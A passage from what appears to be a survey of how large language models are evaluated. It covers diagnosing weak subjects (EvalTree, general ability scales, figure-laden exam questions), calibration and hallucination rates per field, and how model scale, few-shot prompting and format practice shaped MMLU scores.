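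*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this. A language model first describes the ability each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content. A program then groups similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until it reaches single questions. The groups form a tree with broad abilities at the top and narrower ones further down, and the language model writes a summary of each group.

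To find weaknesses, the program starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its large enough subgroups are also below the threshold. Suppose a model is good at basic arithmetic but fails at abstract algebra, which makes its accuracy in algebra overall low. The program would continue down the tree and report abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole.

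On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. A single mathematics score would not show this 26-point difference.

Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, and the method generally found them better than two earlier methods did. When they trained models on extra problems aimed at the weaknesses it found, performance on MATH improved 2.5 times as much as with general mathematics problems. However, the method doesn't correct for testing many groups, so some reported weaknesses may be false alarms.

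A low score can also come from a fault in the evaluation. In Chatbot Arena's user votes, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of questions about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied over those that refused. The low rank therefore reflected the voters' preferences rather than a lack of ability.

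EvalTree's groups depend on the questions in each benchmark, so results from two benchmarks are hard to compare. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates every question on the same fixed scales. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), there are 18 scales for different kinds of reasoning and knowledge. Each runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for demands beyond the highest described level. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

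An evaluator can use such ratings to check which demand is associated with a model's failures. If a model fails chemistry questions that are rated high for quantitative reasoning but correctly answers equally advanced ones that need no calculation, its problem is calculation. The ratings can also help predict whether a model will succeed on questions from new tests, which an average score for a subject can't do. The first version contains only text questions, so it can't identify problems with images.

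Another approach groups questions by which models fail them and ignores their content almost entirely. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, did this with results from 18 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. When Saban ranked a new model's weaknesses using 50 questions spread across the groups, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for 50 random questions.

The evidence for this method is still too weak to rely on. At 100 questions, taking some from each benchmark worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.74. For 12 of the 18 models, 55% of the results were missing, and Saban filled them in with averages. Saban also classed two thirds of the questions used for the grouping as universal failures, which are of little use for telling models apart.

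### Electrical engineering or reading figures

Simple labels added to questions by hand can be enough to suggest why a subject scores low. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* records whether each question includes a figure, such as a circuit diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.9% in computer engineering and 63.7% in electrical engineering. Figures may explain some of the gap, since 61% of the electrical engineering questions had them, compared with 23% in computer engineering.

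The table separates the two kinds of question. The computer engineering figures follow from the study's totals.

| Model and field | Questions without figures | Questions with figures | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer engineering | 83.9% | 54.3% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, electrical engineering | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.7% |
| Grok 4, computer engineering | 82.5% | 50.9% | 75.1% |
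| Grok 4, electrical engineering | 80.8% | 58.4% | 67.2% |

Claude did almost equally well in the two fields on questions of the same kind. An evaluator can work out what it would have scored in electrical engineering if that exam had the same share of figures as the computer engineering exam:

0.765 × 80.1% + 0.235 × 53.1% = 73.8%

The gap shrinks from 13.2 points to 3.1. For Grok 4, the same calculation gives 75.6%, and the 7.9-point gap disappears. A regression on all four models' answers also showed no clear effect of the field after controlling for figures.

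Someone who looked only at the subject scores might have trained Claude on more electrical engineering texts, which probably wouldn't have helped much. Questions with figures may still be harder for another reason, such as the extra steps needed to analyse a circuit. To check, an evaluator could describe each figure in words and ask the questions again. If accuracy rises to the level of the text-only questions, the model had trouble reading the figures.

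### Visual errors on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues labeled the errors instead of the questions. A language model, Claude Fable 5.2, read examples of the 18 models' wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam and chose a main cause for each. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Other errors came from answering the familiar version of a riddle when the question had changed a detail.

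One of the tested models acted as the judge, so Kelly and colleagues repeated the labelling with Gemini 4 Carbon. The second judge labelled 72% of the errors as visual and chose the same cause as the first in 84% of cases. The result doesn't depend on one judge, although human annotators did not systematically validate the labels.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive reasoning about images, attributes 53% of failures to visual perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This suggests that current models share certain visual weaknesses.

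The share of errors that involve images depends partly on how many questions have images. Images accompany 58% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam, so many of the errors would involve images even if models handled text and images equally well. Comparing error rates avoids this problem. If the 58% of questions with images produce 73% of the errors, and the other 42% produce at most 27%, the error rate is at least 1.9 times as high for questions with images.

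The 73% also mostly describes weaker models, because the six lowest-ranked models produced about 65% of all failed answers. Diagnosing a particular model requires that model's own results. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 8.0 points lower on questions with images than on text questions, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46.4 points lower.

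## Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each subject

GPT-3's confidence was clearly misleading in at least one subject when the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and chance could explain much of the largest remaining gap. Later models were well calibrated after pretraining, but the further training that turns them into assistants often made their calibration worse. Current models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

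Evaluators check whether confidence matches accuracy because a model's weakness in a subject does less harm if its confidence is low on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 medical questions right. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 30%, and 15 of them are right. A user can then mostly rely on the confident answers and check the rest. If the model gives all 100 answers a confidence of 95%, the user has to check them all or accept 40 mistakes.

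Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a user can tell which answers to check. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 60% and got 60 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

### Two measures of calibration

Under letter scoring, an evaluator can calculate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D. The evaluator divides each probability by the sum of all four, so that they add up to 1, and takes the highest result as the model's confidence. If the four probabilities are 0.22, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.06, their sum is 0.60 and the confidence in A is 0.22/0.60, or about 37%. With four options, confidence can't fall below 25%.

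The simplest measure for a subject is the gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy. But overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error avoids this by sorting the questions into groups with similar confidence. If group b has n_b questions, an average confidence c_b and an accuracy a_b, and there are N questions in B groups, then

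RMS calibration error = √((n₁(c₁ − a₁)² + … + n_B(c_B − a_B)²) / N)

Here is an invented example with 100 questions in three groups.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 40 | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

Average confidence and accuracy are both 62%, so the gap is zero. The RMS calibration error is √((40 × 20² + 40 × 10² + 20 × 20²)/100), or 16.7 points. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues mainly used the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute differences and gives 16.0 points here. They consider the RMS version better founded in theory but less common.

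Both grouped measures are too high when a subject has few questions, because chance shifts the accuracy of each group. With 100 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an RMS error of about 15 points. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy is less affected by chance, so it is the safer measure for MMLU's small subjects.

### GPT-3's confidence by subject

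Hendrycks and colleagues found that, with zero-shot prompts, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Across the 57 subjects, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.63. With few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81. They concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated, and only somewhat less so with few-shot prompts.

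Each of these maximums is the largest of 57 gaps, so some of its size is due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions in every subject, the standard error of each gap would be just under 5 points, and the largest gap would typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or 12 points.

The zero-shot gap of 24 points is almost five standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 10,000 runs of the whole test, so it is strong evidence of miscalibration. The largest few-shot gap, 14 points, is weak evidence because chance would produce a gap of at least that size in about a fifth of runs.

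Most MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions, so the largest gap expected by chance falls to 10 or 11 points, and the 14-point gap is somewhat stronger evidence. How strong it is also depends on which subject had the gap, since 14 points would be more than five standard errors in a subject with 378 questions.

Sampling noise limits the correlation too. GPT-3's few-shot scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points across subjects, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of up to 5. Even if confidence matched the true accuracies perfectly, the correlation would be only about 0.9, so the measured 0.81 is quite high. Someone without the answer key could have used GPT-3's few-shot confidence to rank its subjects roughly from weak to strong. But a high correlation doesn't prove good calibration, since a model that was 20 points overconfident in every subject could have a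 correlation of 1.

For Elementary Mathematics, Hendrycks and colleagues report a zero-shot RMS calibration error of 19.4%. If they sorted its 378 questions into ten groups, sampling alone would produce an error of about 8 points. Removing that leaves √(19.4² − 8²), or nearly 18 points, so sampling doesn't explain most of the error. GPT-3 was probably overconfident, because it got only 29.9% of these questions right even with worked examples, and its confidence, which can't fall below 25%, had little room to be too low.

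A single mistake is poor evidence of miscalibration. GPT-3 chose a wrong number of human chromosomes with 97.5% confidence, but a perfectly calibrated model would also get one in 40 answers wrong at that confidence.

Faulty questions can also make a model look overconfident. Virology has so many of them that a model that gets 95% of the sound questions right could score only 55% on the whole subject. If the model were 95% confident in every answer, it would appear overconfident by 40 percentage points.

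### Better calibration in larger models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reports that other models of GPT-3's time, such as T5, the basis of UnifiedQA, answered questions accurately but were not well calibrated either. Their calibration improved when researchers phrased each answer in several ways and added retrieved evidence to the question.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the large ones were well calibrated on MMLU. Calibration improved with size and with worked examples. Good calibration also required a format that showed the model the lettered options before it chose one.

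This result is narrow. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D in MMLU questions with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model that weighs the listed options well can therefore still be bad at judging whether any of them is right.

The MMLU result covers the test as a whole, so overconfidence in mathematics could have cancelled out underconfidence in history. Kadavath and colleagues compared individual tasks in BIG-bench, another large collection of tests, and found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task. A low score in a subject is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the model's confidence to be misleading there.

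### Worse calibration after post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and behave as they want. This post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU after pretraining, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the change, because the versions before and after post-training were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people.

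*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple correction fixed most of the damage in their own RLHF models. They raised the temperature to 2.5, which spreads probability more evenly across the options. With temperature T, each option's new probability is

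new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p_A^(1/T) + p_B^(1/T) + p_C^(1/T) + p_D^(1/T))

If the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the confidence from 90% to 57%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy under letter scoring doesn't change. The same temperature worked fairly well on three tests.

The problem also affects newer open models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu and Olmo2-7B. The versions trained directly on people's preferences between answers had the worst calibration. Adjusting the temperature and further fine-tuning for calibration both improved it.

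A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident in law and underconfident in biology. An evaluator could fit a separate temperature for each subject, but would need to set aside questions to do so. MMLU's validation set has an average of 27 questions per subject, so the measured accuracy has a standard error of more than 9 points. Combining related subjects would give more reliable corrections but less detail.

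### Guessing or declining to answer

Letter probabilities aren't available for many leading models, and a model that writes out its reasoning has often settled on an answer before it reaches the letter. An alternative to using these probabilities is to let the model decline to answer. MMLU's scoring discourages this, because declining never earns a mark and a guess might.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, created a test for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that penalises wrong answers. A language model wrote its 6,000 short-answer questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in six fields. The prompt tells the model under test that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Two of the measures are

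hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

Other models guess far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported guessing rates of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on the earlier version of the test. GPT-6 Astra guessed less often without losing accuracy.

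The published figures also show how reliable a model's answers are when it does answer. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions. Dividing that by the 32% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of 69%, although Artificial Analysis listed no model with a higher accuracy. A model can therefore know a lot and still guess often. The table gives this calculation for four models. The last column leaves out partly correct answers, and the 2025 and 2026 rows come from different versions of the test.

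| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Correct, among correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it declined to answer much more often. It was no better at choosing which questions to answer, and the answers it gave were no more reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon had both a low hallucination rate and reliable answers. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

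The hallucination rate depends on whether the model answers or declines each question, so it doesn't measure calibration, which compares stated probabilities with results. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 60% on each of 100 questions and answers them all. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100% because it never declined. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, whether or not its confidence was well calibrated.

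The net score compares these two models more sensibly, giving 60 − 40 = 20 to the one that answers and 0 to the one that declines. If a wrong answer loses w marks and a correct one earns 1, answering raises the expected score when confidence is above w/(1 + w). The net score sets w at 1, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5, which would lower the threshold to 33%. In medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm, an evaluator might set w at 9 and expect the model to decline when its confidence is below 90%.

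An evaluator could give each MMLU question an option to decline to answer, then calculate the same measures for each of the 57 subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with a similar option. But models may avoid the extra option even when they are unsure, as they did with "none of the above".

### Differences between fields

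Jackson and colleagues found that no model had the best net score in all six fields of the original AA-Omniscience. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th of the 36 models overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

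Some of these rankings may be due to chance. The fields average 1,000 questions, so a net score for one field has a standard error of about 2.6 points for a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, whose overall score was only 4.8. Jackson and colleagues ran the test once per model because repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, but a different set of law questions could still have produced a different leader.

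A model can get a high net score in law by answering more questions correctly or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis also colours its chart of the fields by comparing models within each field, so the chart can help a law firm choose between models but doesn't show whether one model guesses more in law than in health. To find that out, an evaluator needs the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers in each field. As Jackson and colleagues warn, the 600 public questions are too few for this, because they average only 100 per field.

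## What the results showed about model size and few-shot prompting

The largest version of GPT-3 answered 43.9% of MMLU's questions correctly, while three smaller versions scored 24.9% to 26.0%, about chance level. One explanation was that only a very large model could hold so much specialised knowledge. Later experiments with other models suggest that small models contain some of the required knowledge but can't use it in MMLU's format. When models are first trained on similar questions, accuracy begins to rise at much smaller sizes.

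### The four versions of GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to four versions of GPT-3 without stating their sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues listed them as having from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. In 2021, Leo Gao of EleutherAI ran the four versions on tests for which OpenAI had published scores by model size. The three smaller versions' scores matched those of models smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed.

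| Version | Parameters, Hendrycks and colleagues | Parameters, EleutherAI | HellaSwag | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 350 million | 43.4% | 25.9% |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 1.3 billion | 54.5% | 24.9% |
| Curie | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 68.5% | 26.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 175 billion | 78.1% | 43.9% |

The evidence is strongest for Ada. It scored 43.4% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a passage. That is close to the 43.6% OpenAI had reported for its model with 350 million parameters and far below the 62.8% for the one with 2.7 billion. Curie's score is between those of the models with 6.7 billion (67.4%) and 13 billion (70.9%) parameters, but closer to that of the smaller model. Gao considered the match suggestive but not conclusive.

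If Gao's estimates are right, Davinci was 26 times as large as the next version, not 13 times. Hendrycks and colleagues tested nothing in between, so we can't tell from their four scores whether accuracy rose suddenly or gradually over that range. But the smaller versions clearly differed in ability, because their HellaSwag scores rose with each increase in size while their MMLU scores stayed flat.

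Ada scored 30.9% in the social sciences and Babbage scored 21.6%. Both scores differ from the 25% expected by chance by several times the standard error, which is about 0.8 points. These differences don't necessarily reflect knowledge, because a preference for one answer letter can also move a score away from 25%.

### What five examples added

Davinci scored about 37.7% with zero-shot prompts, so the five worked examples added 6.2 points. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 17% to 25%. Davinci therefore achieved about two thirds of its lead over guessing without any examples. Accuracy rose steadily as Hendrycks and colleagues increased the number of examples from zero to five.

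Five questions cover very little of a subject, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing the format. An evaluator could check this by using examples from a different subject and seeing whether accuracy stayed near 43.9%.

The smaller versions scored about 25% with or without examples. Either they lacked the knowledge to answer the questions, or five examples were too few to teach them the format. Fine-tuning helps distinguish between these explanations because it can provide thousands of examples.

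### Smaller models after fine-tuning

UnifiedQA's largest variant, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on MMLU and 82.5% in Marketing, its best subject. The variant with 3 billion parameters scored 43.7%, almost the same as Davinci, which has 58 times as many parameters. Even the smallest variant, with 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned three other models on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and on MMLU's example and validation questions. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, RoBERTa 27.9% and ALBERT 27.1%. The smallest UnifiedQA model scored higher than RoBERTa, though it has only about half as many parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed this to the larger pretraining dataset of T5, the model UnifiedQA is built on. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in design and in how the evaluators scored them.

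The leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept for the test lists scores of 43.2% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and 53.9% for one with 175 billion. If Curie had 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised the score of a model that size by 17 points, nearly as much as making it 26 times larger did. The leaderboard doesn't show which questions the models trained on, so they may have learned some new facts as well as the format.

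Fine-tuning helped RoBERTa less in Professional Law, where the model scored 32.8%, or 36.1% with further pretraining on case summaries. If we treat the two results as independent, the 3.3-point gap is 1.9 standard errors, so we can't be sure the summaries helped. Gopher and Chinchilla, which are much larger general-purpose models, later scored well above 36.1%. RoBERTa is so small that we can't tell from this experiment how the summaries would have affected a model as large as GPT-3.

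### Evidence for a threshold

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. MMLU is one of their examples. They compare models by training compute, which they measure in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing. Those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did far better. Wei and colleagues suggested that answering knowledge questions in many fields might require compute beyond this threshold, at least for models that can't look things up.

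Gopher and Chinchilla improved most with model size in the social sciences and humanities, and least in STEM. GPT-3 partly fits this pattern. From Curie to Davinci, accuracy rose by 24.8 points in the social sciences, 22.3 in the "other" subjects, 13.7 in the humanities and 12.4 in STEM. The humanities may rank lower for GPT-3 because two of its weak subjects, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, make up half of the group's questions.

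Some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergence as contested and summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose a model's probability for the right letter rises from 10% to 30%, but a wrong letter still has 35%. Accuracy on that question stays at zero, while a continuous measure would show the progress.

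This argument doesn't explain the jump on MMLU. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved during training. They compared the copies by pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. All three sizes stayed at about 25% on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11%. After that, both accuracy and a continuous measure, the average probability of the correct answer, rose.

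Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so reaching the threshold depends on how well a model predicts text rather than on size alone. A small model can reach it with more training. This helps explain why LLaMA-13B, trained on more text, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

Two of Du and colleagues' results also suggest that the multiple-choice format doesn't explain MMLU's threshold. Accuracy on RACE, a reading test with a similar few-shot format, rose from the start. GSM8K, where models write out their answers, had about the same threshold as MMLU. Du and colleagues think the threshold appears because MMLU and GSM8K are harder.

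### Practice on multiple-choice questions

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined the effect of giving every model the same practice. They fine-tuned 56 pretrained models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, totaling about 30 million tokens. By the formula above, a model like Pythia 6.9B, trained with about 10²² FLOPs, was pretrained on roughly 8,000 times as much text. The fine-tuning could therefore teach the format thoroughly but add relatively few facts.

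They described accuracy A before and after practice with

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is the chance level, c is the point on the compute scale where accuracy starts to rise, and α is the slope after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. Around then, developers began reporting that they added question-and-answer material to pretraining or chose training data based on benchmark results.

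Before the practice, newer models scored over 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones at equal compute. After it, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also eliminated the newer models' advantage without any extra training, by using full-answer scoring and leaving the lettered options out of the prompt. When they instead added lettered options to HellaSwag and to ARC, a test of school science, newer models did much better than older ones, although the two groups had scored about the same on the original versions.

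To study the threshold, the team used only the older models, which had probably been trained less on such questions. The table shows how the results changed.

| | Before practice | After 64,000 practice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at which accuracy starts to rise | about 10²² FLOPs | about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| Pythia model of that scale | 6.9 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Variation in accuracy explained by the logarithm of compute | 63% | 95% |

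Practice reduced the compute needed to beat guessing by a factor of about 17. This is strong evidence that a model can score 25% and still know something about the subjects. After practice, accuracy still rose with compute, and each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a similar shift in OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. More fine-tuning data moved the threshold further towards weaker models. However, they trained the models on MMLU's test questions and scored them on its validation questions, which cover the same subjects. The models could have learned some of the subject matter, so the results are weaker evidence about format alone.

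More direct evidence also suggests that this kind of practice teaches a narrow skill. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that training only on multiple-choice questions mainly raises multiple-choice accuracy and hardly changes how consistently a model answers the same question across formats. Training on several formats improves this consistency substantially.

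These results are compatible with those of Du and colleagues if MMLU requires both knowledge, which grows gradually, and the ability to use it in the test's format, which appears late unless models practice that format. The main difficulty for this account is RACE, because models could handle its similar format early. Perhaps choosing a letter is easier when the answer is in a passage than when the model must recall it.

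### Luck in training

Developers usually train only one model of each size, which hides the effect of luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied this effect by changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting parameters. Repeating a language model's full training would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about 500 million parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, using 80 different seeds for each mixture.

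When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near 0% because the models didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or higher. Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level with 10% MMLU questions. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the clusters weren't just a result of how accuracy was scored.

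Zhao and colleagues conclude that the probability of success can change gradually with model size even when individual training runs show a jump. If 30% of runs at one size score 35% and the rest score 25%, the average is 28%, but a developer who trains one model will see either no progress or a 10-point gain. If the GPT-3 models had been trained with other random seeds, the jump might have appeared at a different size.

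This challenges the idea of one fixed threshold but partly supports the format explanation, since the runs in the low cluster failed at the format. The experiment covers only two small, partly reset models, so it can't show how much luck affected GPT-3.

### The forecast about scaling

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve MMLU. Scaling research at the time suggested that a model ten times as large needed about five times as much training text. Models with trillions of parameters would be very expensive, and suitable text might run out, because people have written far less about obscure fields than about everyday life.

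The forecast was right that size alone would not be enough, but general pretraining improved scores more than expected. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored about 24 points higher than GPT-3, with 175 billion. It had fewer parameters and much more training text than the old rule recommended. In 2023, GPT-4 came close to the estimated expert score with ordinary few-shot prompts.

Small models improved too. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) gives a score of 66.0% for Google's Gemma 7B, 40 points higher than Curie, which is about the same size by Gao's estimate. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the format, since Google chose Gemma's training data partly by benchmark results. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured an average advantage of only about 7 points for newer models. More training text probably explains much of the rest of the gain.

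Researchers have also become better at forecasting from weak models. Snell and colleagues could sometimes predict a threshold using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave models part of a worked solution, which let even weak models solve some problems. They measured how accuracy changed with model scale and the amount of help, then calculated the expected score without help. In one version, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each token.

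This version used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. Its prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, so their results don't show how well it would work on MMLU.

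### Why mathematics improved

The doubt about scaling lasted longest in mathematics. Gopher and Chinchilla used more compute than GPT-3 but hardly improved on its mathematics scores. However, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test run by Epoch AI. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

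Written working explains a large part of the earlier progress. In the experiments by Sprague and colleagues, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in Elementary Mathematics from 46.8% to 88.4%. GPT-3 had scored 29.9% without it, so about 17 points of the improvement came without written working and about 42 came from adding it. This division is rough, because nobody knows how much GPT-3 would have gained from written working on the same questions.

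Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only from about 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. A small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text, so Llama 3.1 8B need not contradict this finding, even though it has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, used about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

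Training on worked solutions also helped. At equal compute, models released after November 2023 scored 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on about 600,000 mathematics problems, and the difference disappeared. Such training can therefore replace a good deal of compute for school mathematics.

OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train o1, its 2024 model, to reason at length before answering. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can often check the final answer.

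Writing out their reasoning can't by itself explain the models' latest gains, because leading models already did this in July 2025, when the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score was about 5%. Most of the rise to 97.6% must come from better training on reasoning, greater scale or both, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.
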